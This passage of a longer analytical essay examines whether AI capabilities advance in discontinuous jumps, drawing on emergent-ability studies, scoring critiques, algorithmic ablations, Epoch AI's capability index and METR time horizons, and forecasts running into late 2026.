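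Brundage also doubts that the result came a decade early. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, and he was off by one year. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead on raw performance, and that it isn't clear whether it was ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort.

That may go a little too far. AlphaGo's neural networks could match the best earlier programs without searching ahead, so better software clearly contributed. Progress also stayed fast. According to *truth from zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, had a rating of 5185 by October 2017. That was around 2,000 points higher than the version in the 2016 paper.

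Whether the jump in Go came from better ideas or a bigger budget matters to a forecast because, as Christiano argued, a crowded field leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. One commenter on Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret American AI project that had spent $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Even that ten-thousandfold difference would have equalled slightly less than four years of growth in computing at the pace of the time. Spending alone can hardly produce a ten-year jump in a field already moving this fast.

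### A base rate for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a robust jump equal to at least a century of progress. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound because its researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps.

Sempere tried to remove that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 12 had a big jump. He guessed that a third of the 12 would survive a closer check, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent after rounding. The guess has some support, because AI Impacts had examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought might have had big jumps and found large, robust ones in three. But he did most of his sorting by reading encyclopedia entries, so the 10 percent is only a rough starting point. He raised it to 30 percent for AI and admitted that he had no principled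 way of doing so.

Turning such a share into a forecast is even harder. In the AI Impacts data, an average trend had a robust century-sized jump in about 0.1 percent of years, and 1.4 percent of new records were jumps of this kind. At the first rate, AI has a 1 percent chance of such a jump in a decade, but at the second, it has about a 50 percent chance if it sets fifty new records in that time. The estimates differ because records in the older trends were often decades apart, whereas new AI models can set several in a year. The yearly rate seems safer to use, but the survey can't show that it applies to AI.

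The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The Great Eastern's 400-year lead was in tonnage, but Sempere found the ship only about 40 years ahead in length. The survey's researchers excluded contrived measures, but AI has so many benchmarks that someone who looks through them after a release can probably find one that jumped. A jump is much stronger evidence if people had chosen the benchmark beforehand and were already competing on it.

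Another commenter on Sempere's post makes the opposite complaint, that someone who digs through archives enough can make any development look continuous. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, and gives the example of large European ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan. That is a reasonable question, but a trend line can't show how abrupt a change was for those people. Sempere replied that he had counted radar as a jump even though it improved gradually over several versions during the war.

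The survey also can't show how common jumps of less than ten years are, the kind at issue in AI. Chess and ImageNet each had a jump of a few years before adjusting for hardware, but two trends are far too few to estimate how often such jumps happen.

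## Training experiments on sudden abilities

AI researchers train the same kind of model at several sizes, or test one model at many points during its training, to see when each ability appears. They usually plot the results against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, rather than calendar time.

In these experiments, pretraining loss falls along a smooth, regular curve as compute grows. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Researchers disagree about whether particular abilities improve as smoothly.

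### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

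Another of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design and about eight times the compute. Some techniques also work only in large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps, the forerunner of today's reasoning models, did not beat asking for the answer directly until models reached around 100 billion parameters.

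An ability that jumps when plotted against training compute may still develop gradually over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If one model lacks an ability and another with ten times the compute has it, models trained with amounts of compute in between might have shown gradual improvement, but nobody trained them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about graphs in which five data points span many orders of magnitude. It also argues that general capabilities, measured across many tasks, tend not to show large jumps.

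### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. If the answer earns credit only when every step is right, then

chance of a correct answer = *p*^*L*

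| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Accuracy on each step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the ten-step score rises more than eightfold. With a hundred steps, nearly all the visible improvement comes after each step is 95 percent reliable. A model's errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

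"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers got credit, scores on problems with longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was gradual.

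They also found that the smaller models' true accuracy had never been zero. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. With a larger set of questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not run this kind of test on other developers' models, so they analyzed published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92 percent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target text exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. For LaMDA, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from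 the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported before, by scoring them with a sharp enough pass mark.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. On six of their tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that picking one option from a list is also scored as all-or-nothing.

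### Tasks where only a complete answer counts

The jumps still matter despite the scoring critique. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical settings, the measure people care about is all-or-nothing. Someone who needs a ten-step calculation gets little from nine correct steps and a wrong result. For this person, the model becomes much more useful when its success rate on the whole calculation rises from 11 percent to 90 percent, even if its accuracy on each step improved gradually.

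Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, because an argument with one false step doesn't prove its conclusion. In 2026, AI systems produced correct proofs on several famous problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the planar unit distance problem. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

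In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof as a written argument and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model solved the problem within 88 hours.

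On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work toward a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

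A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that thezvi also quotes. That nine-year error is the gap between the event and people's expectations, which may have lagged behind the trend, so it isn't a nine-year jump in AI Impacts' sense.

Partial results preceded the full proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that Claude had improved a bound related to the hypothesis after a day and a half of work by about 60 coordinated copies. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on October 6, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. The full proof followed six and a half weeks later. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called it a very big leap and far more shocking than the earlier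 result.

These three results can't show whether the underlying skill jumped, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance between them. The number of solved problems can't show this either. Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems solved since September. A sudden rise in skill would produce such a burst, but so would a steady rise if many open problems were about equally hard for AI. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test several successive models on a set of problems of graded difficulty.

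### Smoother measures and random seeds

Some jumps remain under smoother measures, so scoring can't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using three measures: accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found a jump in a probability-based measure on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which performance jumps even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

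In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 percent answers correctly if the other three get 25, 25 and 20 percent, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40. The score can therefore change while the probability of the right option stays the same.

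Chance in training can also produce jumps. Every training run starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, because large models cost too much to train repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not.

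Suppose the share of successful runs at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see failures, then successes, and conclude that the ability appears at a certain size. Another researcher using different random seeds will see it appear at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where the most common result jumped at a particular size while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created the split.

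The researchers found one real threshold when they varied the number of layers. Some runs with three layers were highly successful, but none with fewer were. Three layers was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. To imitate separate training runs with less computation, they reset the final layers of each model 80 times and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group near 0 percent on MMLU and a group at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25 percent or higher. But the lower group mostly failed to produce answers in the required format, so this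 jump is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

A second experiment shows an abrupt change within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each with a different random seed. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied between seeds, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both of the two largest sizes.

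Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. At the jump, several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use) switched from weighting all positions about equally to focusing on specific ones. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that some jumps reflect a change inside the network. But the skills are tiny, such as copying a number, and many small jumps can add up to smooth overall progress.

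### Predicting a jump beforehand

A jump is easier to plan for if researchers can predict it. Snell and colleagues found a way to predict jumps on some standard tests. They took models too weak to beat chance and finetuned them, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning data makes them succeed earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no finetuning data to estimate when a model without finetuning would begin to succeed.

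In the best cases, this worked with models trained on a quarter of the necessary compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that gives about a year's warning. However, someone has to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it, which rules out abilities nobody has thought to test.

Other methods use finer signals. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures even very small chances of success on a task precisely enough to predict larger models' results from those of small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks inside the network for a mechanism that forms before the ability does. In small models, this gave a forecast for each training run, and the final version of the forecasting rule raised no false alarms in tests on runs that could not acquire the ability. The mechanism was also present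 in an early saved copy of the open model OLMo-2 that did not yet have the ability. But researchers must know which mechanism to look for, and Howe limits the result to small models. One reason to pursue this approach, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a mechanism may develop gradually even when the ability appears suddenly. Tests of behavior alone could miss that build-up.

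Forecasts remain unreliable for many ordinary benchmarks, often for reasons other than sudden jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, while others were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models improved. The pattern could also depend on the details of a study. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

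The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. According to the report, researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet determine whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report gives the example of models becoming much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a change in how people used the models, so it couldn't have been predicted from a graph of scores against model size.

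### A few large innovations or many small ones

Experiments can also test Hanson's claim that progress comes mostly from many small innovations. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on improvements to language-model training introduced between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

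The savings also overlapped. If the individual gains had multiplied together, a small modern model would have needed 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The measured saving was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from many small improvements can therefore greatly overstate their combined effect.

The move from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. At 2023 budgets, they estimate it was 352-fold even for early transformers with a poor balance of model size and training data.

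The second large gain came from balancing model size against the amount of training text. Developers had been increasing model size much faster than training text, until research in 2022 showed that the two should grow at the same rate. By 2023 this correction accounted for a factor of 3.7. Combined with the first large gain and a factor of about 2.6 from everything else, the total gain is roughly 3,360-fold. The two large innovations account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

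These figures strongly suggest that progress came mainly from a few large innovations. If each innovation's size is the logarithm of its gain, the formula gives an effective number of innovations of about 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks less even than a smooth exponential trend would suggest, with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

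But large innovations needn't have caused large jumps. A 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at 2.8-fold a year, an earlier estimate of the average pace. The real step in 2017 was probably smaller than 77-fold, because the comparison is between a basic LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and a transformer with later refinements. Much of the transformer's benefit also arrived only as developers spent more on training, which spread the gains over years.

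The choice of comparison can even determine whether there is a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

The size of the transformer's advantage is uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the scale tested. The total also differs from the earlier estimate of 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5. Better data may account for part of the difference, but the researchers didn't test this.

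Small models are also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between size and loss when only 4 combinations of settings were tried at each size, but an accurate one when 256 were tried. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. An innovation whose benefit grows with compute may also look modest in a small test, and developers may not recognize it until they have paid for a large one.

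## Benchmark trends since 2023

Records of model releases show how fast the frontier has moved in practice, but they are poor evidence about causes, because companies normally change the design, data, training methods and budget together. Training experiments, by contrast, change one thing at a time, usually the size of the model. The two longest release records are the ECI and METR's time horizons. The time horizons come from a single collection of mostly software tasks.

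### How the two scales work

The ECI rests on a formula that gives every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model one unit below it should score 27 percent. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near zero to near 100 percent over a narrower range of capability.

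The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73 percent on an old benchmark and 27 percent on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The new benchmark is then two units harder. If model B takes only the new benchmark and scores 50 percent, it is one unit more capable than A and should score 88 percent on the old one.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, jointly choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the expected scores closest to the real ones. They used no release dates or training budgets, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily over time. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. A single score per model does not show differences between companies. Claude models did better than the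 formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern.

METR starts from human working time. Its original study used 170 tasks from three collections. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the easiest are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest collection gives experts eight hours to make progress on a problem. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results:

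chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 percent.

A model's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The same curve of success rate against task length implies that the model would complete about 30 percent of 20-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model reliably completes all shorter tasks.

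Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual models can still rank quite differently on the two scales. The table combines Epoch AI's index scores with METR's horizons. The last horizon comes from a newer version of METR's task collection.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
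| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same index score, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is twice as long. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 is large on the index but adds few minutes to the time horizon, so whether reasoning models were a jump depends partly on the measure used.

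### The break at reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability, ranking them by how well they predicted the next six months of data. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

On three of the measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. These measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it changed abruptly at a particular moment.

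The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break with much confidence. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress in other areas may have been slower, and workers' ratings of AI on ordinary job tasks follow a flatter curve.

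The two slopes on the ECI are 14 and 6 points a year, but the size of the initial step is hard to determine. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. The 7.5-point gap equals 1.25 years of progress at the slower rate.

That figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals run from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini. The gap would be only 4 points, or eight months, if the true scores lay at the nearest ends of these intervals, and more than three years if they lay at the farthest ends. The longer gap is implausible, because an updated Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same two months later with a much narrower interval.

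The December gap also includes three months of the faster progress that followed the first reasoning models. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, Epoch AI's two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months at the slower rate. A fair estimate of the jump on this index is nine to fifteen months.

METR's time horizons show much less of a jump in 2024. The horizon of o1 was a third longer than that of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two months earlier. That is about three months of progress at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months. The earlier o1-preview had a horizon of only 22 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later and was not a reasoning model. The confidence intervals for all three estimates overlap heavily.

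Since then, the change in slope has mattered more than the initial step. The old trend line on the index, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, while the line for reasoning models reaches 162. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of the 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

### When the pace changed

The date of the change is less certain than the name "reasoning break" suggests. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted two connected line segments to the frontier of the index. The best fit dated the change to April 8, 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the slope rising from about 8 points a year to 15. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, 90 percent of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. The same approach found a later, smaller change in METR's horizons, of 40 percent in October 2024.

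Part of the mismatch comes from the method, which fits two line segments that must meet. These can't represent a sudden step, so a step in September pulls the bend earlier. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A true step in September could therefore easily produce an apparent bend in April.

But progress among ordinary models also sped up in 2024. In Epoch AI's table, their best score barely rose between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next twelve months it rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The rate of 6 points a year is an average of these two periods. At the faster rate, o1's lead in December 2024 is about eight months instead of fifteen.

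The flat first year may partly reflect error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90 percent interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, ordinary models improved more evenly. Otherwise, something besides long written reasoning was already raising scores by mid-2024. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months of one another. They used more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and let models use more computation on each answer. Those changes could have helped ordinary models too.

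After the break, progress on the index was steady. Thirteen reasoning models set or started the record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them scored within 2.2 points of the 14-point line, a gap equal to less than two months of progress. GPT-5, whose release in August 2025 attracted a lot of attention, landed almost exactly on the line. The table omits Claude Mythos Preview, which rose well above Anthropic's own trend, so the steadiness applies only to the models that Epoch AI could score.

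### A plateau that has not arrived

A line can fit well for two years and then bend downward. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the paper from February 2026 that fits METR's data with S-curves, explains how that might happen. It treats a model's time horizon as a product:

horizon = *k* × base × (1 + *m* × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gains from ordinary training, and "reasoning" is the extra ability it gains from training to work through problems. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and *k* and *m* are constants. Because the two are multiplied, reasoning can drive growth just as the base ability levels off, and the total can look exponential throughout. In the paper's fit, the base ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. After that, the total flattens unless developers find another advance of similar size.

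The idea is reasonable and agrees with the ablation experiments, in which a few large innovations produced most of the gains. The fit is weak evidence because it uses 15 models, has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and is tested only on the data used to make it. The paper also compares errors in raw horizon length, which gives most of the weight to the last few models, while METR uses logarithms, so every doubling counts equally.

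The paper's simpler version, which fits one S-curve to the whole record, has already failed. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, which in this case is June 2025. The best model METR had measured by then, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so the curve should level off at roughly three hours. But Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the paper's data, reached nearly five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve.

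The two-curve version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026, and by then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models. The ECI is an indirect check, since it tracks the logarithm of the horizon and would flatten if the horizon did. It seemed to flatten for a while. By mid-August, no model in Epoch AI's table had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of it. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then. A much higher score in November ended the pause.

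That score doesn't refute the paper's general idea, because a new breakthrough could have arrived in the meantime. But then almost any outcome would fit the idea. To test it, someone would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how to recognize one without relying on the rise in scores.

### Whether a point is always the same size

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index means the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 160. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. One degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one point on a test usually isn't the same increase in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50 percent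 better.

Lewis points out that the distances the ECI calculates from benchmark scores depend on the choice of formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as equal to a rise from 73 to 88 percent. Other curves can fit the same scores about as well but give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, since the index looks much the same if each model's score is replaced by its rank.

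Time horizons have a natural zero and a natural unit, but treating capability as proportional to minutes gives odd results. METR's newer task collection puts Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, so that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon tracks capability more closely, and it has risen in a fairly straight line.

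Lewis's more serious objection is that the index may have sped up in 2024 partly because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best. The benchmarks released from 2024 onward also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same gain in ability raises their scores more.

METR's record could have a similar flaw. Its short tasks come from one collection and most of its longer ones from another, and progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the first collection and move on to the second. Long tasks have many steps, so small gains in reliability produce large gains in the score, as they do with multi-step arithmetic. If so, the agreement between the two records is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both may contain the same distortion. WeirdML, a single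 benchmark not assembled from separate collections, showed no acceleration, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The objection probably doesn't fully explain the break. The ECI's formula already gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper tests alone shouldn't bend the trend line. They would bend it only if the logistic shape is wrong for some of them, or if the newer tests measure a different mixture of skills. Both are plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

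The date on which one group of models passes another doesn't depend on the scale having equal intervals, because stretching or squeezing the scale changes the distances between models but not their order. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. The first ordinary model to beat that score was GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. No model on Epoch AI's ordinary trend, which ends with GPT-4.5, reached the level of o1. Reasoning models therefore reached these scores at least several months before ordinary models would have, though tests that favoured them would exaggerate this lead too.

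### A forecast overtaken in a month

A trend is more convincing if it predicts how later models will perform. On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how far METR's time horizon would rise by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

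Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra calls the forecast much too conservative. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it had at the old pace, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 35 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

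It is less clear that Opus 4.6 broke the trend. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard of AI statistics, gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days. At that pace, a model released ten weeks after Opus 4.5 should have had a horizon of about seven hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is well above that, but the 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate is compatible with the faster trend and even with the old one. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, two points below the 14-point line for its release date.

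The wide interval comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the human times for these long tasks are estimates, because paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive. By April 2026 the longest measured horizon had reached about 17 hours, and METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon very likely passed 24 hours during the year, but the 2026 forecast can't be scored properly because these tasks can't distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 100.

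Longer tasks may not fix the problem either. Cotra points out that a one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, whereas a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If AI systems can organize their own work the same way, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks might handle much larger projects without becoming more skilled. The horizon would then rise sharply, more because of how people measure projects than because the model suddenly improved.

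### The autumn of 2026

Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year, reaches about 168 in mid-November if it is extended past its last data point in June. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, reports a top score of 174, set that month by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress. Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for a new record at that date runs from about 164.5 to a little over 174, so the score is just inside the upper end.

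The two figures may not be on quite the same scale, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. GPT-4 scores 122 on the dashboard and 126.2 in Epoch AI's September table. A revision that lowered the oldest models by four points could also have raised the newest ones. However, the dashboard may have used a second version of GPT-4, from June 2023, which scores 121.9 in the September table. In that case, the scale has hardly changed and the November gain is real. The frontier would then have risen 11.5 points in about five months, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a pace of roughly 26 points a year.

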